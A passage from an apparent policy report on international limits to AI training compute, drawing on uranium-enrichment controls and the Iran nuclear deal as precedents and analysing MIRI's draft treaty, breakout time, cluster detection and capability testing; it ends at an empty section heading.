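More chips mean more large training runs, even if methods do not improve. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, will have been released by the end of 2028. Their median estimate is 165, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. For models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, the median is 81, with an interval of 45 to 148.

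They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. To divide this training compute among models of different sizes, they used the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models ten times as large received about ten times as much compute in total. Each tenfold range of sizes therefore contains roughly the same number of models. As the largest runs grow, more of these ranges lie above any fixed threshold.

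When Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025, about 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and 2 of those with more than 10^26. The first model above 10^25 was probably GPT-4, in March 2023, so developers had been adding about 15 a year. To reach the bottom of the forecast interval by the end of 2028, developers would have to add about 20 a year, and to reach the median, about 36. That is plausible, since the number added each year was already rising. But sales of computing power have been growing 2.5-fold a year, well below the 4.1-fold growth in use that the forecast assumes. Kumar and Manning think their median is more likely to be too low than too high, because their data include only models that are notable, for example for their cost or number of users.

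A relative threshold gives a much steadier count. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 new models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. An inspectorate could plan for that number, but the rule would exempt increasingly powerful models as the largest run grew.

The forecast covers developers everywhere, so it does not show how many of these models would come from non-parties. It also leaves out some capable models, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which falls below both thresholds.

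## Uranium enrichment as a precedent

Governments have tried to stop nuclear weapons from spreading by controlling equipment for enriching uranium, the hardest step in making one kind of nuclear bomb. This equipment is the closest parallel to AI chips. In 1945 enrichment required one of the largest industrial projects in history. By the 1960s a small team could do it, at least in principle, yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today. Researchers disagree about how much controls on technology have limited that number.

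### Separative work

About 7 in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Nearly all the rest are uranium-238, which is about 1% heavier. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and bomb designers prefer about 90%. The two kinds of atom are chemically identical, so an enrichment plant has to separate them by their small difference in weight, repeating the process many times.

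Engineers measure the work of enriching uranium in separative work units, which depend on how much uranium a plant produces and how far it changes the mixture, whatever the method. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, treats about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90% uranium-235 as enough for one bomb. By the standard formula, making that much from natural uranium takes roughly 5,400 units if the plant's waste contains 0.3% uranium-235.

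Most of the work of enriching uranium comes at the beginning. Natural uranium has 7 light atoms in every 1,000. A plant that keeps all 7 has to remove 800 heavy atoms to reach 3.5%, then only about 190 more to reach 90%. Enriching uranium to 3.5% takes more than 70% of the separative work needed to make bomb material. A plant that fuels one large reactor does about 120,000 units of separative work a year, so it could instead make enough material for about twenty bombs.

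### From Oak Ridge to a cafeteria

The Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, relied mainly on two methods to enrich uranium. Electromagnetic separation uses magnets to bend a beam of charged uranium atoms. The lighter atoms curve more sharply and land in a different container. The machines were so large, and copper so scarce, that the builders borrowed more than 13,000 tonnes of silver from the US Treasury for the wiring.

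In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules pass slightly more often. Each pass raises the ratio of light to heavy atoms by at most 0.4%, so a plant needs well over a thousand passes in a row. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp on the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The plant covered 44 acres under one roof, employed some 12,000 people at its wartime peak, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit.

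A gas centrifuge spins the gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. Even a basic one raises the ratio by 20% or more, so 30 to 40 stages are enough. The Manhattan Project had tried centrifuges and dropped them because they kept breaking down. Scientists whom the Soviet Union had captured in Germany solved the problem after the war. One of them, the Austrian Gernot Zippe, left the Soviet Union in 1956. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, he realised at a conference the next year how advanced the Soviet designs were, and then patented the short centrifuge. He later rebuilt the Soviet machine at the University of Virginia.

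American officials then wanted to know how easily others could do the same. The company Union Carbide gave the job to a team of no more than 15 people. National Security Archive (2012), drawing on Kemp's research, recounts that within 15 months the team could make every component themselves and had a cascade, a group of linked centrifuges, working at 80% efficiency.

| Method | Electricity for a small weapons plant | Size and visibility |
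|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic | Very high | Large machines, though Iraq hid an unfinished programme until 1991 |
| Gaseous diffusion | Hundreds of megawatts, perhaps thousands | Huge buildings that give off a great deal of heat |
| Gas centrifuge | About 4 megawatts | An ordinary-looking building of modest size |
| Laser | Possibly less than a centrifuge plant | Possibly smaller still |

The figures for diffusion and centrifuges come from a 1960 Union Carbide study. In a passage that Milan quotes, Kemp says that a centrifuge plant able to make one bomb's worth of uranium a year would fit in a high-school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator, and that it might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

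If the electricity needed for enrichment fell a hundredfold between 1945 and 1960, it fell by an average of about 1.36-fold a year, which is slower than nearly every estimate of how fast AI training gets cheaper. Almost all of the fall came from one invention, the centrifuge, whose basic design has changed little since. More states later became able to build one.

### Secrecy, the treaty and the suppliers

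The United States tried to restrict centrifuges before they were very useful for making weapons. In 1954 Brazil asked to buy three from a company in occupied West Germany, and the occupation authorities refused at American urging. Brazil got them a few years later, when they were slightly obsolete, according to Burr (2015), a historian who published the declassified documents.

Union Carbide's 1960 study caused more alarm. The company estimated that an industrial country such as Sweden could produce weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges in about 5 years and a less developed one such as Brazil in 6.5. A non-industrial country such as Egypt would take about 8 years and need outside help. Officials at the US Atomic Energy Commission thought that 20 to 30 countries had the necessary skills. The most advanced programme they knew of was West Germany's, and it was entirely open.

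In 1960 and 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands therefore reached a "gentlemen's agreement" to classify their centrifuge research. Few of those involved expected it to solve the problem. British experts pointed out that anyone could already build inefficient centrifuges from published work, and that these would be good enough for a bomb. John McCone, the commission's chairman, doubted that secrecy would hold but thought it "worth trying". The talks leaked, and the New York Times reported on its front page how promising the technology was.

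A second Union Carbide study, in 1964, estimated that an industrial country would need 8 years without any knowledge of American work and 5 years with some. For a less developed country, it estimated 9 and 7 years. Successfully keeping the methods secret would therefore gain roughly two or three years. However, the actual programmes that started from simple designs went much faster than the contractor forecast.

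The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 addressed states' motives for building nuclear weapons as well as their means. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the members with nuclear weapons would eventually disarm. Knox and Squassoni (2021) count 57 members at the end of 1970 and 191 today. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, counts only nine states known or suspected to have carried out secret nuclear work after joining, most of which stopped well short of a weapon. North Korea left the treaty and then tested a bomb in 2006.

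Governments have usually tightened the rules after a failure. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on what they may sell and on what conditions. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden from them. The suppliers then extended their controls to equipment with both civilian and nuclear uses, and in 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol. States that accept the protocol let inspectors visit places they have not declared as nuclear sites.

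### The Khan network

The secrecy agreement lasted about fifteen years before a spy defeated it. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a contractor to Urenco, the British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. He copied centrifuge designs and took them home to Pakistan. Burr notes that the designs alone were not enough, so Khan's organisation also set up a secret network to buy parts and machine tools abroad.

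The network later began selling to other countries. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 and kept its programme largely secret until 2002. Libya and North Korea also became customers, but Iraq turned Khan down because it feared a trap.

The political scientist Montgomery argues in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies* that Khan did not greatly speed up the spread of nuclear weapons. Urenco had already abandoned the design Khan stole, which was for a long, complicated centrifuge prone to vibration. The stolen plans were incomplete and did not explain why the designers had chosen particular materials and dimensions. Pakistan had been planning a simpler machine and had to redo all its plans when it switched to Khan's design. Kemp estimates that Pakistan took six years to finish its centrifuge, while countries that developed simple ones themselves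 took two on average.

Buying from Khan also exposed the buyers to detection and sabotage. Because the customers used the same parts, intelligence agencies learned what to look for. By 2000 the American and British agencies knew that Khan was supplying Libya, and in 2003 they tracked a shipment from the factory and had it stopped at sea. Libya gave up its programme. Knowing the design also helped the saboteurs who damaged Iran's centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer virus. North Korea did better by choosing a more advanced Pakistani centrifuge and making the parts at home, but the first bomb it tested used plutonium, so Khan did not bring that test forward.

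### Whether controls explain the restraint

In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that technology stopped being the main obstacle decades ago. Kemp studied the history of some twenty centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Kemp concludes that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any material that exporters control. Jenkins puts the number of countries that had built centrifuges unaided at thirteen, while Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) puts it at fourteen.

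In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp suggests that few of the states able to make the material built bombs because most governments valued their trade and security ties with countries such as the United States more than a weapon. The general condemnation of nuclear weapons also discouraged them. Italy and Sweden, for example, developed centrifuges but went no further. Kemp therefore wants governments to pay more attention to why states want the bomb while keeping controls, which still make the work harder and keep better centrifuges scarce.

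Critics point to the countries that did want bombs. *Exporting the Bomb* and *Peddling Peril* (both discussed in Carnegie 2010) describe how other states, companies and smugglers help most would-be nuclear powers. *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation* argues that Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges without foreign purchases. Kemp partly agrees, saying that Libya and possibly Iraq failed because they could not run a research programme, and that export controls made that weakness worse.

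The two sides are partly counting different states. Kemp counts every state that built a centrifuge, and many of those had good engineers and little wish for a bomb. The critics count states that badly wanted a bomb, several of which had weak industries. Motives probably explain most of the first group's restraint, while controls slowed the second group and made its purchases easier to trace.

Montgomery's comparison of six years with two also supports Kemp's argument. Pakistan lost time because it used a bad stolen design when a simple one would have worked, and another government could learn from that mistake. Controls and surveillance are much less effective against a state that knows it can manage without imports than against one that has to import what it needs.

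### Laser enrichment

Lasers may make enrichment easier still. A laser tuned to the right colour excites uranium-235 but not uranium-238, so in principle each step could separate far more than a centrifuge does. Several countries spent decades on the idea with little commercial success.

The most advanced laser process is Silex, an Australian invention whose details the American and Australian governments have classified. *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, describes how GE Hitachi applied in 2009 for an American licence to build a commercial plant. The company stood to make large profits if lasers proved cheaper than centrifuges, but electricity customers would have gained little. Critics worried that success would show other countries that the method worked, and that a secret laser plant might be even harder to find than a centrifuge plant.

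The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission granted the licence in 2012, but GE Hitachi never built the plant. Global Laser Enrichment, which now owns the rights, applied in 2025 to build one in Kentucky. So the United States has chosen to develop the technology and guard its details, much as four governments did with centrifuges in 1960. Nobody knows yet whether the secrecy will last longer this time, but a working commercial plant would reveal that the process works, which is the most useful fact about it.

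### Breakout time in the Iran agreement

The 2015 agreement with Iran, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, left Iran with a working enrichment industry but limited its size, so that other governments would have time to react if Iran decided to build a bomb. The negotiators measured that time as breakout time, which is how long Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. Before the talks, it was two to three months, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2021). The negotiators aimed to extend it to a year.

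Iran had about 19,000 centrifuges. The agreement let it enrich with 5,060 of the oldest type for ten years and keep at most 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium gas, as Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* sets out. The arithmetic is fairly simple. If each of these centrifuges does about 0.9 separative work units a year, a common estimate, all of them together do

5,060 × 0.9 ≈ 4,550 units a year

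Making a bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units of enrichment work. The permitted stockpile contains about 200 kilograms of uranium that Iran has already done much of the work of enriching, so using it saves roughly 900 units. The remaining 4,500 units would take Iran almost exactly one year.

Both limits were necessary. With the same 5,060 centrifuges but about 1,300 kilograms of the gas, Iran would have had enough partly enriched uranium for a bomb and could have finished enriching it in about four months. The agreement also barred Iran from using newer centrifuges to build up enriched uranium, and restricted how many it could test. Newer centrifuges enrich uranium several times as fast, so limiting the number of machines would have achieved little without also limiting their quality.

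One weakness of breakout estimates is that they assume Iran would use its declared plants, where inspectors would almost certainly notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* describes a secret plant as more likely. The agreement tried to address this risk with much closer monitoring, but the one-year breakout estimate did not measure how well that monitoring would work.

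The limits were also temporary. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), they would have kept breakout time at a year or more for at least ten years, and some would have begun to expire in January 2026. But the United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran started to exceed the limits the following year. By December 2020, breakout time had fallen to three or four months.

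In April 2021 Iran began enriching uranium to 60%. *Escalation timeline*, from the Washington advocacy group FDD, puts the work of reaching that level at 99% of the effort needed for weapons-grade uranium, and the standard formula gives 98 or 99%. Even the 5,060 centrifuges that the agreement allowed could have finished enriching enough uranium for one bomb in less than two weeks. Before June 2025, the US government thought Iran might need as little as one week.

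Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a clause in the UN resolution that endorsed the 2015 nuclear agreement to restore earlier sanctions and a ban on Iranian enrichment (Arms Control Association, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Iran maintains that the Security Council's role ended in October 2025, when the resolution was due to expire. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

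Nobody outside Iran can now calculate a breakout time. The IAEA's last estimate, from just before the first strikes, was that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, enough for perhaps ten bombs if enriched further. Inspectors have not been able to check the stockpile since (Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026)). Iran had also declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, the day before the bombing began. The IAEA had planned to visit it on the first day of the war and still does not know exactly where it is (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

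The nuclear agreement with Iran worked as intended while Iran complied, and it ended for political reasons, not because enrichment had become easier. The strikes destroyed machines, but they also left inspectors not knowing where the uranium was. A coalition that bombed the data centres of a state outside an AI agreement could likewise lose track of any chips that survived.

### How far the comparison holds

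A large advantage in controlling uranium is that physics fixes roughly how much of it a bomb needs and how much separative work it takes to produce that amount. A better centrifuge helps only a state that builds or buys it, whereas a better training method often works on chips a non-party already owns. If centrifuges could be improved in the same way, a published article could have made every centrifuge in Iran ten times as productive overnight. With a tenfold improvement each year, the agreement's one-year breakout time would have fallen to about five weeks by its first anniversary. Any breakout time set for AI has to allow for such improvements.

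AI models are also easier to copy than enrichment technology. Khan's customers received incomplete drawings and second-hand parts, and then spent years getting them to work. A stolen or published AI model is complete, and any number of states can run it at once. Training methods are more like centrifuge designs, because a team needs practical skill to use them. Montgomery's evidence about Pakistan and Libya is therefore much more relevant to a state outside the agreement that has to train its own model than to one that can download a model.

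Chips are easier to control than centrifuges. More than a dozen countries built centrifuges without help, and the Union Carbide team was small enough to fit in a classroom, but no country makes the most advanced AI chips entirely on its own. Kemp's main argument, that controls fail because nearly everyone can make the equipment, therefore does not apply to AI chips today.

But the nuclear controls started early. When four governments agreed on secrecy in 1960 and 1961, American experts knew of no one who had run even two centrifuges connected together. An AI agreement signed now would come after companies had sold tens of millions of H100-equivalents.

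Inspectors would also have fewer clues. Enrichment leaves traces of uranium, which have exposed undeclared work in Iran, while training leaves nothing similar. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 14 megawatts with its cooling, more than three times what Union Carbide expected a small centrifuge plant to use, so it may be harder to hide than centrifuges. But 290 H100s, enough for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, draw only 0.4 megawatts and are probably easier to hide.

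The restraint that Kemp describes may be the hardest part of this precedent to apply to AI. A government that gives up nuclear weapons loses nothing it could have sold, and it can still buy fuel for its reactors. Advanced AI is valuable to ordinary businesses, and the same model may be both a commercial product and a danger. Sweden could stop at centrifuges with little harm to its economy, but a country that stopped short of advanced AI might give up much more. Its neighbours would also not necessarily think worse of it if it went ahead.

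## Compute limits that are lowered over time

A limit on AI training compute would have to keep falling to hold capability steady, unlike the cap on Iran's centrifuges. MIRI's draft treaty includes a procedure for lowering the limit. How long such a limit could work depends largely on how small a cluster inspectors can find.

### The limits in the draft treaty

Scher and colleagues would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. To carry out a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data to the coalition's technical body, use only methods on an approved list, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. The technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying capabilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no approval.

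Models that already exist have a separate limit. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. The weights of many are public, so the coalition could not stop people from using them. It would instead ban anyone from using more than 10^23 FLOP to train them further.

To make these limits enforceable, parties would register every set of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and house it in a facility that inspectors monitor. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also proposed a moratorium on training above a set threshold.

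Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 FLOP because it was slightly below the compute used to train near-frontier models in August 2025, which left some margin for better training methods. Much of that margin is probably gone. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, a training run of 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP in December 2026 achieves what 10^24 FLOP did sixteen months earlier. At 10-fold a year, 4.6 × 10^22 FLOP is enough. MIRI's summary from May 2026 still lists the original limits.

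### Who can change the limits

Normally, the technical body would propose a new limit, and any member of the treaty's Executive Council could veto it. The council would begin with only two members, the United States and China. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training limits, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

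This makes it quick to lower a limit but hard to keep it low. Either government could restore the old limit by withholding its approval, and one might well want to if its companies had more to lose than the other's. Scher and colleagues leave open whether the head of the technical body could issue the same emergency change again. The agreement could instead include a schedule of cuts that would take effect unless both members of the council agreed to suspend them.

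The draft also provides for a conference every three years to review the whole agreement. Over three years, the compute needed for a given capability would fall 27-fold if it fell 3-fold each year, and 1,000-fold if it fell 10-fold each year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the interval may need to be shorter.

The European Union has a slower procedure, but its changes take effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects. The European Commission's *Article 51*, an online version of the AI Act, still set the threshold at 10^25 FLOP as of July 2026, and it requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's *Article 97* requires it to consult experts first and allows the Parliament or the Council to revoke its power to make such changes. *Article 97 exercise of the delegation*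 gives either body three months to block a change and lets it extend that period to six. If the compute needed falls 10-fold a year, it can fall by a factor of three in six months.

So far, the pressure in Europe has been to raise the threshold. In 2025, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local companies (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*). The European Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold (LexisNexis, 2026, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*). As of April 2026, it had not committed to a change, although experts and governments had urged one (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

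The EU wants to single out the most capable models, so it makes sense to raise its threshold once ordinary models pass it. MIRI's limits have to fall because they are meant to keep a fixed level of capability out of reach, even as reaching it takes less compute.

### How soon a permitted cluster is enough

The permitted cluster of 16 H100s matters most, because nobody would be watching it. At 40% of its rated speed, it performs

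16 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second

It would therefore need about five years for a run of 10^24 FLOP and 18 days for one of 10^22. Scher and colleagues estimate two years for the larger run and about a week for the smaller one, because they assume 50% utilization and a less precise number format that doubles the chip's speed.

Suppose a capability takes 10^24 FLOP to train on the day the agreement begins. Once better methods have cut that a hundredfold, a permitted cluster can train it in 18 days. If the compute needed falls by a factor of g each year, the hundredfold cut takes ln(100)/ln(g) years, which is 4.2 years when g is 3 and 2 years when g is 10.

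A violator would not have to wait that long, because an unmonitored cluster could run for a year or more. Starting a five-year run immediately would be slower than waiting, because methods would improve so much during the run. The fastest plan is to wait until the run would take 1/ln(g) years, where g is the factor by which training efficiency improves each year, and then start. If efficiency triples each year, the violator would wait about eighteen months and then train for eleven months.

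| Years after signing | g = 1.6 | g = 3 | g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the run would take one year | 3.4 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Until the run would take 18 days | 9.8 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Earliest date a run could finish | 3.9 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

These dates are for a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train at signing, and Scher and colleagues did not expect models trained at that scale with the methods of mid-2025 to be dangerous. If a dangerous model needed 10^26 FLOP at signing, every date would be 4.2 years later if the compute requirement fell 3-fold a year, and 2 years later if it fell 10-fold a year. The calculation assumes that the operator knows the best methods.

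An operator could also link several permitted clusters. A hundred of them could complete 10^24 FLOP in 18 days if they lost no time exchanging data. The draft treaty defines a cluster to include all chips that work together, wherever they are, so linking them would be illegal, but inspectors would have to discover it. Barnett suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of traffic, although a skilled adversary might disguise them. A limit on the total memory of unmonitored clusters could also help, and the draft already sets one at 1,280 gigabytes.

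The limit on further training of existing models is weaker still. From the day the agreement took effect, a permitted cluster could reach 10^23 FLOP in six months. DeepSeek trained one of its distilled models to reason with less than a hundredth of that compute. The best public models have also improved greatly since Scher and colleagues chose this limit, so there is a good case for lowering it first.

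### What keeping pace would require

To keep the same safety margin, the coalition would have to divide all its limits by g every year. The table shows the largest training run allowed and the number of H100s an owner could keep without monitoring.

| Years after signing | Largest run, g = 3 | H100s, g = 3 | Largest run, g = 10 | H100s, g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 16 | 10^24 | 16 |
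| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 5.3 | 10^23 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 1.8 | 10^22 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 0.6 | 10^21 | 0.016 |

An H100 has 3 to 10 times the computing power of most home computers, according to MIRI. If the limit fell 3-fold a year, the permitted cluster would therefore be down to the computing power of a home computer after about three and a half to four and a half years. If it fell 10-fold a year, this would take around two years.

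If the limits fell exactly as fast as methods improved, the best model a university could train without permission would stay equally good, but the university would lose the benefit of progress and much of its independence. If the limits fell 3-fold a year, a standard server with eight H100s would be over the limit after one year, so the university would have to move it to a monitored site and use it remotely. Scher and colleagues do not consider this especially burdensome, because many researchers already rent computers in distant data centres.

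Getting permission to train would be a bigger burden. At $2 an hour for each H100, the price Epoch AI used for DeepSeek's chips, a run of 10^22 FLOP costs about $14,000. After two years of 10-fold annual cuts, any run above 10^20 FLOP, or about $140 of computing, would need approval. Sending inspectors from two governments to watch a run that small, such as a student's experiment, would make little sense. The coalition would need a faster procedure for small runs, which would also be easier to abuse.

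Some of the people affected by lower limits would not benefit from better AI methods. The draft covers any powerful set of chips that could train or run AI, including every supercomputer. A group that simulates the climate on such chips would need as many operations as before, so a lower limit would reduce the simulations it could run unless it moved to a monitored site.

Companies could keep running existing models in monitored data centres, and the technical body could make exceptions to the training limits for medical technology, self-driving cars and other uses it considered safe. As the limits fell, a growing number of ordinary products would need an exception. Officials would have to decide whether each model was really specialised, the sort of judgement that a simple compute limit was meant to avoid.

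### Finding ever smaller clusters

Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 chips are easy to find, and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Satellites and electricity records help find the largest sites. For small clusters, the authorities would have to rely more on sales records, payments to owners who hand over chips, and undercover operations against smugglers.

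Their plan would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, more than 1,000 by day 10, and more than 100 by day 100. Clusters of 16 to 100 would take two years, and the timetable's entry for a single H100 is "Never".

The falling compute needed for training is a serious problem for lowering the limits indefinitely. If it fell 10-fold a year, the permitted cluster would have to shrink from 16 H100s to one after 14 months, before inspectors had finished finding clusters of 16. At 3-fold a year, the limit would reach one H100, which the plan treats as impossible to enforce, after two and a half years. That is only six months after the first search would end. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because smaller limits are increasingly hard to enforce, though they think the number may have to fall to 8. Lowering it to 8 would offset less than eight months of progress at 3-fold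 a year.

International inspections would not scale well either. The draft allows at most 20 short-notice inspections a year in each country unless the council agrees to more. That might be enough to investigate suspicious data centres, but it would be little help in finding cupboards with a few chips in them.

Barnett wants governments to require that new AI chips work only if they can prove their location, so that inspectors would not need to find each one. Scher and colleagues, relying on an earlier study, expect secure monitoring devices to take two to five years to develop. Governments would then have to install them, and owners of hidden chips would not come forward. The coalition would benefit most if this work were finished before the agreement began.

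### Where lower limits stop working

Barnett expects compute limits to fail once one consumer graphics card is enough to train a dangerous model. They could become impractical well before then, because inspectors would already be looking for very small clusters. The limits also never bind states that have not joined the agreement.

The coalition may not notice when it is running out of time. Barnett argues that there is no clear point of no return, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Governments might learn only afterwards that they had passed such a point. Barnett therefore recommends acting before the evidence is clear.

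This is an argument for starting with low compute limits. If the first limits were ten times lower than seemed necessary, the coalition would gain a year or two. But it would have to search for very small clusters from the beginning, and it would restrict many harmless projects to guard against a danger that might be further away than it thought. Slowing the improvement of methods would be a less burdensome way to gain time, and Barnett thinks some limits on AI research would be necessary if governments wanted to restrain progress for more than a few months.

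### Limits set by breakout time

A September 2026 proposal would base compute limits on breakout time, as negotiators did for Iran's nuclear program. Breakout time here is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a dangerous one. The coalition would keep that time at two to three years or more.

The time left before a dangerous capability matters because AI helps to build better AI. A model might be harmless itself but speed up the next steps so much that other governments could not react. If progress is fastest just before a dangerous capability is reached, a limit set just below that level gives very little warning. The target of two to three years' warning is deliberately generous because the estimates are so uncertain. If the true figure were a third of a three-year estimate, governments would still have a year.

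The coalition could lengthen breakout time by allowing only weaker models or fewer chips, so it would have some choice about what to give up. If someone published a more efficient training method, the coalition could compensate by tightening either limit. The proposal includes destroying the weights of some of the most capable existing models. If every copy were destroyed, anyone who broke the agreement would lose a starting point. Destroying the weights would also take away products people already use, whereas MIRI's draft tries to keep existing models available.

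Breakout time gives the coalition a better reason for choosing a particular compute limit, but the coalition would still have to keep lowering that limit. Under the formula for T, keeping a group with a constant stock of chips three years away from a dangerous model would mean limiting it to 1/27 of the compute it currently needs at g = 3, or 1/1,000 at g = 10. A year later, the group would be only two years away. To restore the third year, the coalition would have to cut the group's compute by another factor of g, as in the table of falling limits.

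Preventing a dangerous training run is much harder when a party has large data centres. Suppose a dangerous model needs 10^27 FLOP and a government expels the inspectors from sites with a million H100s. Those chips could complete the run in about a month if the government already had the methods and data. A cap on permitted training runs would not prevent this, however low it was. The coalition would have to remove chips, be able to disable them remotely, or stop the government by force.

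Scher and colleagues considered destroying chips to lengthen breakout time, but decided that the benefit was not clearly worth losing the chips' useful applications, because they think inspectors can track the chips. Their draft instead requires a country to give twelve months' notice before leaving and to surrender or disable its large clusters during that time. This helps if a government follows the withdrawal rules, but one that wanted to break out would have little reason to do so.

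The biggest difficulty is that nobody can measure how close a state is to a dangerous capability. Inspectors in Iran could weigh the uranium and count the centrifuges. AI inspectors can count chips, but they don't know whether a dangerous model needs 10^26 or 10^28 FLOP. At g = 10, that uncertainty alone changes the estimated breakout time by two years, the shortest breakout time the proposal would accept.

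The speed of progress is uncertain too, especially if AI does more of the research. A group that starts with a thousandth of the compute it needs would wait three years if the requirement fell 10-fold a year. If AI doubled the pace of research from the start, the requirement would fall 100-fold a year and the wait would be eighteen months. If the pace began at 10-fold a year and then doubled every year, the wait would be about nineteen months. A three-year target allows for errors of this size, but a one-year target would not.

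### Capability tests instead of compute

Many critics think compute is a poor measure of danger. In a 2024 essay on the limits of compute thresholds, the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing rapidly. Two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly because one had better data. The draft treaty's definition of training also leaves out the compute an existing model uses to write examples for a new one, so a distilled model can be far more capable than one would expect from its own training compute.

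An alternative is to test what models can do. The EU's law already does this in part. A model counts as a systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", and using more than 10^25 FLOP in training only creates a presumption that it does. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk. According to Bertuzzi, Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, has supported both revising the threshold and letting developers rebut the presumption.

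Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but capabilities can't be tested until a model exists. That may be soon enough for a company deciding whether to sell the model, but it is late for a coalition trying to prevent the model from being built. Testing the model repeatedly during training would help, and the draft agreement lets the technical body ask for unfinished versions.

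Tests are also hard to use between rival governments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) explains that the government doing the testing has to know that it has the right model. Both sides also need to protect their secrets, and the test has to detect the capability in question. Chips that run only code both governments have approved could help confirm the model's identity and protect secrets, but current chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. Even with perfect chips, a test could still fail to detect the capability. Barnett warns that benchmarks often miss important abilities and are difficult to translate into a level of risk.

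Checking compute is also difficult. Inspectors could verify a data centre's declared work by repeating part of it, but they would need computers that both sides trusted. A simpler method is to restrict how quickly data can move between groups of chips. Large training runs need much more of this communication than running finished models does, so the chips could still serve customers but would be inefficient for training. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising options, although it requires physical access to the data centre.

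Rival governments therefore have a better chance of checking compute than capabilities. Capability tests would be most useful for deciding how far to lower the compute limits. Under the draft treaty, the technical body would test models that developers had trained with permission. If this year's models trained with 10^22 FLOP matched last year's trained with 10^23, the coalition would have a direct estimate of g under the agreement and could lower its limits accordingly. The estimate would be too low if someone had found a better method and kept it secret.

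## Keeping efficiency research from non-parties

Lower compute limits do not bind a state that has not joined the agreement. The coalition may still be able to influence how fast training gets cheaper for that state, because most new methods come from companies and universities in countries that would probably be parties. It could try to keep these methods from reaching non-parties, or it could stop its own researchers from developing them.

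### How methods reach outsiders

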